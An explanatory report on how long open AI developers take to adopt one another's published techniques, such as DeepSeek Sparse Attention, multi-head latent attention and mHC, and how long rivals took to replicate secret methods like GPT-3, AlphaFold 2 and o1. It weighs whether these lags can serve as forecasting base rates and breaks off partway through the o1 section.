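# Can adoption lags between open AI developers predict how soon frontier methods are replicated?

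## What is an adoption lag, and when can it serve as a base rate?

An adoption lag is the time between when one AI developer publishes a technique and when another releases a model that uses it. Outsiders can measure these lags because a number of developers, many of them Chinese, let anyone download their models and describe in technical reports how they built them. The lags interest forecasters because they suggest how long a developer remains the only one using a method it invented.

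On 29 September 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released an experimental language model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp (Caixin, *DeepSeek Unveils New Model With Sparse Attention, Slashes API Costs*, 2025). The model had a new component, DeepSeek Sparse Attention. Attention is the step in which a language model weighs each piece of a text (a token) against the others, and the computation it requires grows with the square of the text's length. DeepSeek added a small indexer that picks out the tokens that matter, so the model can skip the rest. With the announcement, DeepSeek (2025) published the model's weights, a technical report and the key code for running the method on graphics chips.

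Another Chinese developer, Zhipu AI (Z.ai), released GLM-5 on 11 February 2026 (Willison, 2026). Zhipu's technical report, *GLM-5* (2026), lists the adoption of DeepSeek Sparse Attention first among the model's technical contributions. The adoption lag was 135 days, or about four and a half months.

A forecaster would like to infer from this that if a developer publishes a comparable technique today, a rival will ship it by the spring. A more ambitious inference is that rivals may take about as long to obtain a method that a leading laboratory has kept secret. Known lags often fall between about two and twelve months, a range narrow enough to be useful if it holds for new cases. Can these lags serve as base rates for when others will replicate a new frontier method, including a secret one? Did the lags really shrink between 2024 and 2026, and if so, what does that imply for how long any developer's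 lead lasts?

### Open and closed models, techniques and capabilities

An open-weight model is one whose weights, the numbers set during training, anyone can download. A closed model runs only on its developer's service. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of an online community that runs open models at home, uses "open model" both for releases of weights alone and for releases that include the training data and code. The difference matters for working out when a developer adopted a technique. Someone who has the weights and the code to run them can see how the model is built, but not how it was trained. For training methods, outsiders depend on what the developer chooses to document.

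A technique is a way of building or training a model. A capability is something the model can do, usually measured by a test score. DeepSeek's release shows the difference, because the company trained the new model in the same way as its predecessor, V3.1-Terminus, to isolate the effect of sparse attention. DeepSeek reports that both models scored 85.0 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, and that the score on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition rose from 88.4 to 89.3. Sparse attention made long texts cheaper to process but left the scores about the same, so benchmark scores alone would not have revealed the new technique.

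A developer can also gain a rival's capabilities without adopting its techniques. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from a research organisation that tracks AI progress, distinguishes two ways for a developer with little computing power to catch up. Such a developer can replicate a rival's innovations or train on the outputs of the rival's models, which is known as distillation. The essay reports that a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, trained on outputs of DeepSeek's R1, scored 72.6% on AIME against R1's own 79.8%, without its makers having to repeat R1's training.

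Replication means reproducing a method or its result without the inventor's help, whether or not the inventor published it. Adopting a published technique is an easy case. A harder case is AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. According to Epoch AI, a small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release, with limited public information.

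### Three clocks

People who say that one developer is "six months behind" another may be timing any of three different things.

| Clock | Starts when | Stops when |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | a developer publishes a technique | another developer releases a model that uses it |
| Capability | a closed model reaches a score in public | an open-weight model reaches the same score |
| Discovery | a developer has a method or model internally | an outside developer matches it in public |

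The 135-day lag for GLM-5 comes from the adoption clock, and choosing when to start that clock takes some judgement even with good records. DeepSeek released the finished V3.2 model on 1 December 2025, and counting from then would shorten the lag to 72 days. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the report on the finished model, cites an earlier conference paper on a related design called native sparse attention, so the count could also start with that paper. For forecasting, the natural start is the first public description detailed enough to build from, which here appeared in September.

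The stop date can also depend on which release counts. The Chinese company Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own service on 23 October 2026 and promised the weights by 4 November (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). The choice of release could change the lag by up to twelve days, which hardly matters for a lag of a year but does for a lag of two months.

It is harder to say what counts as using a technique. GLM-5 also has multi-latent attention, an earlier DeepSeek design that saves memory, but Zhipu's engineers found that it did worse than an older design under their own training recipe. They changed how their optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters during training, treated the attention layers, and then altered the layers' dimensions to suit different chips. Most people would call this adoption, but a stricter definition might exclude it, which would leave fewer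 and longer lags. The 135 days is also only Zhipu's lag. The first-adopter lag, that of the quickest outside developer, is shorter if another developer shipped the technique sooner.

The capability clock measures what this literature calls the capability gap. In *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, the clock starts when a closed model first crosses a threshold score and stops when an open model first crosses the same one. The thresholds are usually five percentage points apart. OpenAI's o1-preview came out on 12 September 2024 and DeepSeek's R1 on 20 January 2025, so the gap is about 4.3 months for each threshold where o1-preview was the first closed model to cross and R1 was the first open one.

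Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) started from the same closed model, o1-preview, but got a lag twice as long. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, they averaged several benchmarks into one score and found that R1 still fell 12.1 points short. By this measure, the gap closed only with an updated R1 in May 2025, after 8.5 months. Both figures are valid, because R1 had matched o1-preview on some thresholds but not on the composite score.

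The measured lag also depends on how strictly a match is defined, even when the measure of capability stays the same. Epoch AI (2026) uses its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single scale fitted statistically to many benchmarks. It put the average gap at four months for the first five months of 2026, counting an open model as level with an earlier closed one unless the closed one was significantly better. The gap would have been six months if the open model's estimated score had to be strictly higher.

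The 4.3 months from o1-preview to R1 and the four and a half months from DeepSeek's sparse attention to GLM-5 measure different things, even though they are nearly equal. Zhipu had a technical report and working code, and it shipped the same technique. DeepSeek was working from a closed model whose maker kept the method secret, and that interval ends when DeepSeek matched the model's scores, by whatever method. The two kinds of interval may turn out to be similar in general, but that would have to be shown and can't be assumed from these two numbers.

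The discovery clock matters most for a developer's lead, but its start date is rarely public. Occasionally, published dates reveal part of the delay before release. Cloutier and colleagues note that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before OpenAI released it. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Anthropic's staff had access to a model called Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before its launch on 7 April, though it adds that the staff version may not have been quite the same model. The discovery clock includes this hold-back time, during which only the developer knows what it has, plus the time rivals need after the public release. GPT-4's hold-back time of about seven months is a minimum for its methods, because the people who trained it had worked out how to do so before training ended.

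### Looking back and looking forward

A capability gap can also be measured backward or forward in time. The backward-looking gap is the time since the frontier was at the follower's current level, and the forward-looking gap is the time the follower will need to reach today's frontier.

Suppose the best closed model scores 70 today and the best open one scores 60. If closed models passed 60 six months ago, the backward-looking gap is six months. Closed models gained ten points in that time, a rate of 20 points a year. If open models gain only 12 points a year, the forward-looking gap is the ten months they will need to reach 70. In general, suppose the follower is *d* points behind, the frontier gains *a* points a year and the follower gains *b*. The backward-looking gap is then *d*/*a* years and the forward-looking gap is *d*/*b* years, so the two are equal only when the frontier and the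 follower improve at the same rate.

Most published figures are backward-looking because they can be calculated from existing records. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculates the gap as the open model's release date minus the earliest date on which any proprietary model scored at least as high. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the proprietary frontier on 3 December 2026. A forward-looking gap is a forecast and requires an assumption about *b*, which is in dispute.

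Backward-looking and forward-looking gaps can differ considerably. When Moonshot released its earlier model Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, scaling01 placed it 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on the ECI. The same analysis projected that Chinese developers would match Mythos Preview about 8.6 to 11 months after that model's April launch, depending on whose trend it extended. Counted from Kimi K3's release, those dates were only about five to eight months away. A forward-looking gap is therefore ambiguous unless its start date is given.

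### What makes a base rate informative

A base rate is the frequency or typical duration found in a set of similar past cases, called the reference class. Forecasters start from it before considering the particulars of a new case. If half of all published attention designs had appeared in another developer's model within eight months, a sensible first guess would be that the next design has a 50% chance of doing the same. Such a guess is not very useful unless three conditions hold.

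Past lags can serve as a base rate only if the past cases resemble the new one in whatever drives the lag. DeepSeek Sparse Attention was unusually easy to adopt because a developer can add it to a model it has already trained. Zhipu did so with a short warm-up and then 20 billion tokens of further training, out of 28.5 trillion for the whole model. DeepSeek had used 943.7 billion tokens for the same conversion. A technique that requires training a new model from scratch takes longer to adopt. Epoch AI supposes that a training run takes about three months, and a rival would have to wait for it even if it understood the method on the first day. If the method is secret, rivals also need time to work out what it is. Lags for published designs that come with code and can be added to existing models will therefore be too short to predict the lag in either case.

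The reference class must also include techniques that no other developer has adopted. Suppose ten techniques were published a year ago. Four reached another developer's model, after an average of four months, and six have not yet done so. The base rate for adoption within a year is then 40%, and a forecaster who saw only the four adopted techniques would be badly overconfident. The other six are censored cases, meaning we know only that their lags exceed twelve months.

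Lists of adoptions omit such cases by definition, but technical reports sometimes record them. Before settling on sparse attention, Zhipu's engineers tried other ways of reducing attention's compute on a smaller model. One method limited alternate layers to a sliding window of nearby tokens, and lowered the score on a test of retrieval from long texts by 30 points. Another, Gated DeltaNet, replaced standard attention in half the layers with a running summary that takes less compute, and lowered the score by 11 points. *GLM-5* reports both results, and Zhipu used neither method in the final model. But this shows only what one developer decided for one model, and other developers may well have decided differently. Anyone counting adoptions therefore has to specify in advance which developers count.

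Finally, the process that produces the lags has to be stable, or change in a way the forecaster knows. Cloutier and colleagues argue that open models take half as long to catch up in each new era. If that is right, an average over past eras will overestimate the next lag, and the forecaster should halve the latest one instead. But the pattern rests on only three eras, and *How far behind are open models?* reports that the gap has grown since January 2025.

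A first-adopter lag can also fall because there are more developers, even if none of them works faster. Suppose each developer takes a year on average to adopt a technique, independently of the others and with the same chance of doing so in any month. The first of two such developers will adopt it after six months on average, and the first of six will adopt it after two months. A forecaster who sees first-adopter lags shrink therefore has to check how many developers could have adopted each technique at the time before concluding that techniques have become easier to copy.

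## How long do open developers take to adopt each other's published techniques?

Outsiders can trace a technique from one developer to the next because developers usually credit what they borrow. Alibaba's report on its 2024 model Qwen2 cites the Google paper behind the model's attention design, and the Qwen3 report cites the source of another component. In *The novelty exposed*, Türkoğlu (2026) checked seven technical reports and found that all of them credited the sources of the components examined.

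For open models of 2026, the lags below use the release dates in *LLM Architecture Gallery*, Raschka's catalogue of model designs. For earlier models, they use the month of the technical report, or of the release if there was no report. Reports sometimes come out a month or two after the model, so some of the older lags are slightly too long. All lags run from calendar month to calendar month, so the 135 days that Zhipu took to ship DeepSeek Sparse Attention count as five months. Every first-adopter lag is a maximum, because a small laboratory may have used the technique before the earliest known adopter.

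### Fifteen techniques and their adopters

Most of the fifteen techniques change attention. As a language model generates text, it stores a key vector and a value vector for every earlier token, and in long texts these fill much of the chip's memory. Attention runs in parallel "heads", and in the original design each head has its own keys and values. Grouped-query attention lets several heads share one set. Multi-head latent attention, which GLM-5 uses (see the previous section), compresses keys and values into one shorter vector and stores only that. QK-norm rescales the keys, and the queries that the model compares with them, to keep training stable. Gated attention multiplies attention's output by numbers between 0 and 1 that depend on the current token, so the model can reduce parts of the output.

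Other designs save computation on long texts. DeepSeek Sparse Attention's indexer selects up to 2,048 earlier tokens for each new one, but it still scores every earlier token in every layer. IndexCache reduces this scoring by reusing one layer's selections in other layers. Heavily compressed attention, part of DeepSeek's V4 models, stores one entry for a long run of tokens, while ordinary attention stores one for each token. Moonshot's Kimi Delta Attention refines Gated DeltaNet by controlling more finely what its running summary discards.

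Three techniques alter other parts of the network. A mixture-of-experts model processes each token with only a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. Fine-grained experts are smaller and more numerous than those in earlier designs. Hyper-Connections widen the path that carries information from layer to layer, and manifold-constrained Hyper-Connections (mHC) keep the wider path stable.

The remaining three are training methods. With multi-token prediction, a model learns to predict the next several tokens, which also helps it draft text faster. Muon is an optimiser that evens out the size of each update across directions. Group Relative Policy Optimisation (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to the same question and rewards each according to how it compares with the group's average.

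| Technique | Published | First outside adopter | Lag (months) | Later adopters (lag in months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QK-norm | Google, Feb 2023 | Adept, Persimmon-8B, Sept 2023 | 7 | Ai2, OLMo 2 (23); Alibaba, Qwen3 (27) |
| Grouped-query attention | Google, May 2023 | Meta, Llama 2, July 2023 | 2 | Mistral, Mistral 7B (5); Alibaba, Qwen2 (14) |
| Fine-grained experts | DeepSeek, Jan 2024 | Alibaba, Qwen1.5-MoE, Mar 2024 | 2 | Ai2, OLMoE (8) |
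| GRPO | DeepSeek, Feb 2024 | Alibaba, Qwen2.5-Math, Sept 2024 | 7 | Mistral, Magistral (16) |
| Multi-token prediction | Meta, Apr 2024 | DeepSeek, V3, Dec 2024 | 8 | Zhipu, GLM-4.5 (16) |
| Multi-head latent attention | DeepSeek, May 2024 | OpenBMB, MiniCPM3, Sept 2024 | 4 | Moonshot, Kimi K2 (14); Zhipu, GLM-5 (21) |
| Hyper-Connections | ByteDance, Sept 2024 | DeepSeek, V4, Apr 2026 | 19 | None found |
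| Muon | Keller Jordan and colleagues, Dec 2024 | Moonshot, Moonlight, Feb 2025 | 2 | Zhipu, GLM-4.5 (8) |
| Gated DeltaNet | MIT and NVIDIA, Dec 2024 | Alibaba, Qwen3-Next, Sept 2025 | 9 | Moonshot, Kimi Linear, modified (10) |
| Gated attention | Alibaba, May 2025 | Arcee, Trinity Large, Jan 2026 | 8 | Upstage, Solar Open 2 (14) |
| DeepSeek Sparse Attention | DeepSeek, Sept 2025 | Zhipu, GLM-5, Feb 2026 | 5 | Tencent, Hy4-preview (11); Mistral, Large 4 (13) |
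| Kimi Delta Attention | Moonshot, Oct 2025 | Upstage, Solar Open 2, July 2026 | 9 | Ant Group, Ling 3.0 Flash (10); Zhipu, GLM-5.3-Flash (10) |
| mHC | DeepSeek, Dec 2025 | Motif, Motif 3 Beta, July 2026 | 7 | Zhipu, GLM-5.3-Flash (8); Baidu, ERNIE 5.5 Flash (11) |
| IndexCache | Tsinghua and Zhipu, Mar 2026 | Tencent, Hy4-preview, Aug 2026 | 5 | Mistral, Large 4 (7) |
| Heavily compressed attention | DeepSeek, Apr 2026 | Baidu, ERNIE 5.5 Flash, Nov 2026 | 7 | None found |

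The fifteen first-adopter lags range from 2 to 19 months, with a median of 7, and eleven of them fall between 4 and 9 months. The nineteen later adoptions took 5 to 27 months, with a median of 11, and nearly half took longer than a year. The recent techniques have no very long lags yet, partly because they have not been public long enough.

Changing one or two dates would not alter the first-adopter median, because four of the fifteen lags are exactly seven months. The later-adopter median depends more on which adopters are included, and a complete count for a single technique gives a better idea of how a typical developer behaves.

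Raschka's *Attention Mechanism Distribution*, a tally of 138 models, lists fourteen that use DeepSeek Sparse Attention. Thirteen come from seven outside developers: Zhipu, Tencent, Mistral, Moonshot, Baidu, the maker of a model named Naive-N0.5-Flash, and the Russian bank Sber, which makes GigaChat. Raschka's catalogue gives release dates for the first such model from six of them. Zhipu's GLM-5 came 135 days after DeepSeek's release, and the other five came after 333, 363, 395, 401 and 402 days. The median of the six is 379 days, nearly three times Zhipu's lag. None of the other five developers shipped the technique before late August 2026, though a forecaster who took GLM-5 as typical would have expected them to do so early that year.

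The start date can matter as much as the choice of adopter. ByteByteGo's *The Architecture Behind Open-Source LLMs* describes Moonshot as adopting DeepSeek's architecture "within months" for Kimi K2. That is right counting from DeepSeek-V3, which came out seven months before K2. But DeepSeek had introduced multi-head latent attention in its previous model, V2, fourteen months before K2. Similarly, Moonshot adopted Muon two months after the December 2024 write-up, but the code had been circulating for about two months by then, so the lag could just as well be four months.

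### Developers that had not adopted a technique

Attention designs are the best place to look for developers that did not adopt a technique, because anyone can see the design in the published weights and code. This table lists well-known open-model developers that had not used a given design in any model in Raschka's tally by early December 2026.

| Design | Months since publication | Developers without it |
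|---|---|---|
| Multi-head latent attention | 31 | Alibaba, Amazon, Cohere, Google, Meta, MiniMax, NVIDIA, Xiaomi |
| DeepSeek Sparse Attention | 15 | Alibaba, Amazon, Google, Meta, Meituan, MiniMax, NVIDIA, StepFun |
| Kimi Delta Attention | 14 | Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, MiniMax, Mistral, Tencent |
| Heavily compressed attention | 8 | Alibaba, Google, Meituan, Meta, Mistral, Moonshot, Tencent, Zhipu |

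After 31 months, 36 of the 138 models use multi-head latent attention or a close relative, while 96 use grouped-query attention or a relative of it. Most of the companies in the first row have trained several new models since 2024 and chose the older design each time, so the gap is not due to developers being slow to switch.

Many non-adopters solved the same problem in another way. Alibaba, MiniMax and StepFun each built their own sparse attention. *LongCat Sparse Attention* (2026) describes a variant of DeepSeek's built by Meituan, a Chinese delivery company that also develops models. Counting this as an adoption would be reasonable, and would raise the number of outside adopters to eight but hardly change the median. Developers have also used alternatives to mHC. Moonshot's Kimi K3 links distant layers differently, and Upstage's Solar Open 2 keeps the plain connections that mHC was meant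 to improve on.

A developer with a satisfactory design of its own may never switch, so these cases shouldn't all be counted as delayed adoptions. But a rejection isn't always permanent. Zhipu left Gated DeltaNet out of GLM-5, then six months later released GLM-5.3-Flash with 34 layers of Kimi Delta Attention, a close relative of Gated DeltaNet, and 11 layers of its former design.

A list of non-adopters would be much less reliable for training methods, because a developer that used GRPO or Muon without disclosing it would be wrongly included.

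### Where the months go

To adopt a technique, a developer has to notice it, test it on a small model, wait for a training run that can include it, complete that run, and then finish and release the model. Copying the code is rarely the slow part. Türkoğlu compared the library code for Qwen3 with that for Meta's Llama and found that QK-norm required adding two lines and changing two, yet Qwen3 appeared 27 months after the technique.

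A developer can easily wait longer for its next training run than it spends testing a technique. Suppose it starts a new base model every eight months and finishes testing at a random point in that cycle. It will wait four months on average before training begins. If testing takes one month, training takes three and finishing the model takes one, the average lag is nine months, even if the developer noticed the technique on the day it came out. A technique that can be added to an existing model avoids most of this delay.

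Zhipu adopted DeepSeek Sparse Attention quickly. Its engineers can't have taken long to notice the technique, given how fully DeepSeek had documented it. They then tried it on a small model, GLM-4.7-Flash, first freezing the model and training only the new indexer for 1,000 steps. On RULER, a test of finding information in long texts, the score at 128,000 tokens fell from 79.21 to 71.35. Then they trained the indexer and the model together on 150 billion tokens, after which the score was within 0.35 points of the original. According to *GLM-5*, the trained model beat the original at some shorter lengths.

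Converting the full-sized model took less training than converting the small one. The warm-up used about 2.8 billion tokens (1,000 steps of 14 sequences, each 202,752 tokens long), and the rest of the conversion used another 20 billion. Zhipu's engineers started from a base model that had already finished its main and long-text training, so they could test sparse attention during that training and didn't have to decide on it beforehand. Zhipu has not published a timeline, so it isn't known how the 135 days were divided among the tests, the conversion and the reinforcement learning that followed.

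Zhipu took much longer to adopt another technique in the same model. GLM-5 was its first large model with multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek had introduced 21 months earlier, compared with a five-month lag for the previous technique. Zhipu's previous base model, GLM-4.5, had used grouped-query attention, and the new design changes the shape of the attention layers, so the natural time to switch was the next base model. The new design also scored lower than grouped-query attention in its first test, with 48.9 against 53.3 on BBH, a set of reasoning problems, and 33.5 against 38.5 on the programming test HumanEval. Applying the Muon optimiser to each head separately, as described earlier, raised the scores to 51.8 and 36.7.

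Hyper-Connections took nineteen months to reach another developer's large model, and here most of the delay came from a flaw in the technique. In an ordinary network, each layer adds its output to a single stream of information, so that layer *l* turns *x* into *x* + *F*(*x*). Researchers at ByteDance replaced the single stream with several parallel ones, *X*, and let the network learn how to mix them:

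*X*ₗ₊₁ = *B*ₗ*X*ₗ + *C*ₗ*F*(*A*ₗ*X*ₗ)

Here *A* combines the streams into the layer's input, *C* distributes the layer's output back to the streams, and *B* mixes the streams. A signal passing from the first layer to the last is multiplied by each *B* matrix along the way. If each one enlarges the signal by 10%, it becomes about 335 times as large after 61 layers, the depth of the larger V4 model. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that training with the original design frequently became unstable when many layers were stacked.

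DeepSeek solved this by restricting *B* to matrices with no negative entries whose rows and columns each sum to one. Each new stream is then a weighted average of the old ones, so it can't be larger than the largest of them. The product of any number of such matrices has the same property, so this limit holds however many layers are stacked. To get such a matrix, the training code alternately rescales the rows and columns until each sums to one.

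DeepSeek published this version in December 2025, fifteen months after ByteDance's paper, and released V4 four months later, in April 2026. Some of the fifteen months went into finding and fixing the instability, but some must have been a wait for a new flagship model to use the technique in, because DeepSeek's main models between V3 in December 2024 and V4 all descended from V3's base. How much time went to each is unknown.

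When the South Korean developer Motif adopted the repaired version, mHC, seven months later, its engineers found that repeated amplification could still produce extreme values in a deep network. *Motif 3* (2026) reports that they changed the scaling of each layer's output to prevent this, and did the sensitive steps at higher numerical precision.

Upstage, also South Korean, followed a more ordinary path with Kimi Delta Attention. Its report on the earlier Solar Open 1, which used only standard attention, appeared in January 2026, three months after Moonshot published the new design. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Upstage tested every proposed change for the successor on a 10-billion-parameter model. The largest gain came from combining linear attention (Moonshot's running summary) with removing explicit position signals. The test model reached a given loss, a measure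 of prediction error, with about 83% of the tokens that the old design needed. Upstage then trained the full model on about 12 trillion tokens and released it on 22 July, nine months after Moonshot's paper. Almost all of the full model's weights started from random values because only 2.3% could come from its predecessor.

A long lag can include months when the developer wasn't working on any of these stages. DeepSeek's sparse attention was available from September 2025, but Moonshot launched Kimi K3 without it in July 2026. Moonshot then converted 24 of K3's layers to sparse attention for Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it released 100 days after K3's. The lag was fourteen months, and about ten of them passed before the work started, unless Moonshot began the conversion before K3 came out. The company may have had other priorities, or may not have needed the savings until K3 had many users.

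### Does adoption show that a technique works?

In a study published in November 2026, Türkoğlu looked more broadly at how much developers borrow. The study used the transformers library of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. The library contains reference code for many of those models. For each of the 164 language-model architectures with a known date of addition, Türkoğlu checked three core blocks: the attention block, the feed-forward block that processes each token separately, and the decoder layer that combines the two.

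Two of the 15 architectures added in 2023 took at least two of the three blocks from another model, as did 17 of 30 in 2024, 39 of 48 in 2025, and 38 of 43 in 2026 by mid-November. Taken at face value, these counts mean that borrowing rose from 13% of new designs in 2023 to 81% in 2025.

Part of that rise reflects a change in how the library's maintainers work. Around 2024, they began to write each new model as an edit of an older one, so taking blocks from existing models became the normal way to add a new one. Türkoğlu's data can't separate this from a real change in how developers design models. The figures also don't measure how quickly developers adopt new techniques. Llama, which came out in early 2023, supplies 80 of the 288 borrowed blocks, and DeepSeek-V3 comes second with 13. A model that reuses a block from Llama is following a settled convention rather than copying a recent technique.

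In the second half of the study, Türkoğlu examined the evidence developers give for their own novelties. In a random sample of 40 technical reports, 28 contained a total of 73 claims to a new architecture or training method. Only 19 of these claims (26%) came with a controlled test, in which the developer trained the model with and without the new part and kept its size, data and amount of training the same. For another 20, the developer compared models that also differed in other ways. The remaining 34 had no comparison.

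These counts are uncertain, partly because no person has checked the coding. Two language models coded the reports, a third settled their disagreements, and a script confirmed that each quotation was in the text. One report, on Meituan's LongCat-Flash, accounts for nine of the 27 claims from 2025, none of them controlled. The study also excluded papers about a single component. It found three claims and no comparisons for DeepSeek-V4, but DeepSeek had tested mHC in one of the excluded papers.

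Still, a forecaster can't assume that a technique in a successful model contributed to its success. Türkoğlu cites a 2021 experiment in which Narang and colleagues tested many proposed changes to the standard architecture in one shared codebase and found that most didn't improve performance there. Zhao and colleagues got the same result in 2026 with models of 1 to 3 billion parameters. A developer that copies a rival's whole design may copy parts that don't improve performance, and those parts begin to look essential once several developers have copied them.

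Adoption is better evidence that a technique works when the adopter ran its own test, since a rival has no reason to exaggerate the merits of someone else's technique. Zhipu's engineers fine-tuned versions of GLM-5's base model with and without sparse attention on the same data, and the two tied in both training loss and benchmark scores. That is good evidence for DeepSeek's claim that the technique reduces the computation needed for long texts without making the model worse. Before fine-tuning, though, the sparse version had gained 6.3 points on one long-text question-answering test and lost 3.3 on another.

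An adopter may also confirm less than the original claim. By Zhipu's figures, multi-head latent attention did worse than the older design until the company fixed it, and then about matched it. Zhipu adopted it to save memory. Two developers reached opposite conclusions about Gated DeltaNet. Zhipu found that it reduced accuracy when retrofitted to an existing model, while Alibaba used it in 45 of Qwen3.5's 60 layers. Both could be right, because Alibaba was designing a new model rather than converting a finished one.

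The table includes only techniques that somebody adopted, so the median of seven months applies to techniques that did spread. It is not an estimate of how likely a newly published technique is to be adopted. The sample of 40 reports contained 73 claimed novelties, almost five times the fifteen techniques in the table, and it is unknown how many of them ever reached another developer's model.

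## How long have rivals taken to reproduce methods that were kept secret?

When a developer keeps a method secret, there is no publication date to count from, so the lag has to run from when the developer first shows the result in public to when an outsider shows a comparable one. How much outsiders know at the start varies widely. OpenAI described its language model GPT-3 in a long paper but held back the model and the training software. DeepMind outlined AlphaFold 2 at a conference seven months before publishing the method. OpenAI announced o1 in a blog post that included very little about how to train such a model.

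### GPT-3

OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, in May 2020. Ben Cottier's *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, published by Rethink Priorities, examines how GPT-3 and eight similar models were developed. It found that DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, seven months after the GPT-3 paper, while Meta released the first successful copy, OPT-175B, after 23 months.

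The two lags differ partly because they measure different things. Cottier counts a model as a replication only if its developer trained it from scratch with the same architecture and its benchmark scores are within 2% of the original's. Gopher doesn't qualify because it had a different design and better scores. The seven-month lag also runs from the publication of the GPT-3 paper to the end of Gopher's training in December 2020, and DeepMind published nothing about Gopher for another year. The lag between the two announcements was about eighteen months. Cottier estimates that OpenAI could have published the GPT-3 paper about four months earlier than it did. Counting from that earlier date to the end of Gopher's training gives eleven months, which is the closest estimate here of OpenAI's real lead over DeepMind.

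Outsiders could read how GPT-3 worked, but training a model of that size meant splitting the work across a very large number of chips, and OpenAI hadn't released its software for doing so. Cottier concludes that the main obstacle was computing power, followed by engineers with the right experience. Data and ideas held developers up much less. OpenAI's final training run cost an estimated $12 million (90% interval: $5 million to $33 million). Meta's final run two years later cost an estimated $1.7 million ($1.5 million to $2.3 million). Including trial runs and experiments, the estimates are $49 million for OpenAI and $6 million for Meta. Much of the saving came from newer chips, which could be up to six times as efficient as the ones OpenAI had used. Meta's engineers could also use open-source training tools that had improved since GPT-3.

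Meta took an estimated 78 days to go from starting the project to having a trained model, and published about four months after training ended. About sixteen of the 23 months must therefore have passed before the project began. A forecaster who treated all 23 months as the time needed to copy GPT-3 would overestimate how difficult the work was.

DeepMind and Google already had the chips and the engineers. In Cottier's account, they lacked the insight that models like GPT-3 would be so useful and that the benefits of making them larger were so predictable. DeepMind was closer to that insight and had begun to scale up its language models before GPT-3 appeared, so Gopher's seven months don't measure how long a lab would need if it started only after GPT-3's release.

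Cottier also estimates that if OpenAI had published neither GPT-3 nor its earlier work on scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size, data and computing power, another developer would have made one of the two discoveries within about six months, with a 90% interval of 1 to 18 months. That is slightly less than the seven months DeepMind took with access to the paper, but finding the scaling laws would have been enough, and that takes far less computing power than training a 175-billion-parameter model. The estimate is a judgement about something that never happened, and its interval is too wide to rule out much.

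### AlphaFold

DeepMind presented AlphaFold 2 at the conference for CASP14, a blind test of systems that predict a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. The conference opened on 30 November 2020, but DeepMind did not publish the method until 15 July 2021. A mostly academic team led from the University of Washington published its own system, RoseTTAFold, on the same day.

The team had started from five design points that DeepMind described at the conference. As Baek, DiMaio and colleagues (2021), in *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network*, list them, AlphaFold 2:

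- took in the aligned sequences of related proteins directly, instead of statistics calculated from them;
- used attention in place of convolution, which handles distant parts of a sequence less well;
- passed information back and forth between two tracks, one for the sequence and one for the distances between its parts;
- refined the positions of the atoms directly, with a network whose output turns with the molecule when the molecule is rotated;
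- trained all of this as a single network, from the final positions back to the input.

Epoch AI notes that outsiders didn't know DeepMind's detailed architecture, loss functions (the measures of error that training reduces) or training tricks. Baek and colleagues had to work out for themselves how to pass information between the network's tracks, and tried many ways. They first built a two-track network that clearly beat their earlier system, the next best after AlphaFold 2 at CASP14. Then they added a third track for positions in space, which improved the results again. Their hardware didn't have enough memory to train on large proteins whole, so they trained on fragments totalling 260 amino acids and combined the predictions.

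RoseTTAFold came close to AlphaFold 2's accuracy. On the CASP14 proteins, it scored about 80% to AlphaFold 2's 90% on a measure of how well the predicted shape fits the true one, by Epoch AI's reading of the published chart. It beat every other public server in a continuous blind test on 69 proteins in May and June 2021. The gap with AlphaFold 2 may have been due to RoseTTAFold's smaller models or less effective design, but Baek and colleagues also point out that DeepMind had reported using several graphics chips for days on a single prediction. After searching for related sequences, one version of RoseTTAFold needed about ten minutes on one chip for a protein of moderate size.

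By a stricter standard, replication took much longer. *OpenProteinSet*, a paper from August 2023, describes AlphaFold 2 as "previously unreplicated", 25 months after DeepMind published the method. It reports that OpenFold, a reconstruction based on the published method, averaged 73.8 on 90 protein domains from the next CASP, while AlphaFold 2 averaged 74.6, a difference well within the margin of error. The OpenFold team still relied on AlphaFold 2's own weights to generate part of the training data, because training the whole system from nothing was too expensive.

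In May 2024, DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs published AlphaFold 3, which also predicts how proteins bind to other molecules. They described the method but released no code, and outsiders could use the model only through a website with restrictions. Four months later, the start-up Chai Discovery released Chai-1 and reported about the same accuracy on a standard test of predicting how small molecules bind to proteins. DeepMind released AlphaFold 3's code that November. This case is more like the published techniques in the previous section, because Chai's engineers could read the design they were rebuilding.

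### OpenAI's o1

OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the model had learned through reinforcement learning to work through a long chain of thought before answering, and its accuracy kept rising with more of this training and with more time to think. OpenAI published several of the model's chains of thought as examples but hid the rest from users, citing "competitive advantage" among its reasons. The post doesn't explain how OpenAI rewarded the model, what problems it trained on, or whether it searched through alternative lines of reasoning.

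Outsiders tried several guesses about how o1 worked. In October, *OpenR* (2024), an early attempt at an open version, did not settle whether the advance lay in the model itself or in prompts around it. For *O1 Replication Journey* (2024), researchers studied OpenAI's examples, built trees with one reasoning step per node, and used another model to score every step. The developer of g1, perhaps the earliest attempt, only prompted an existing model to reflect and propose several solutions. *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024), a roadmap for reproducing o1, notes that the developer never tested g1 on reasoning benchmarks.

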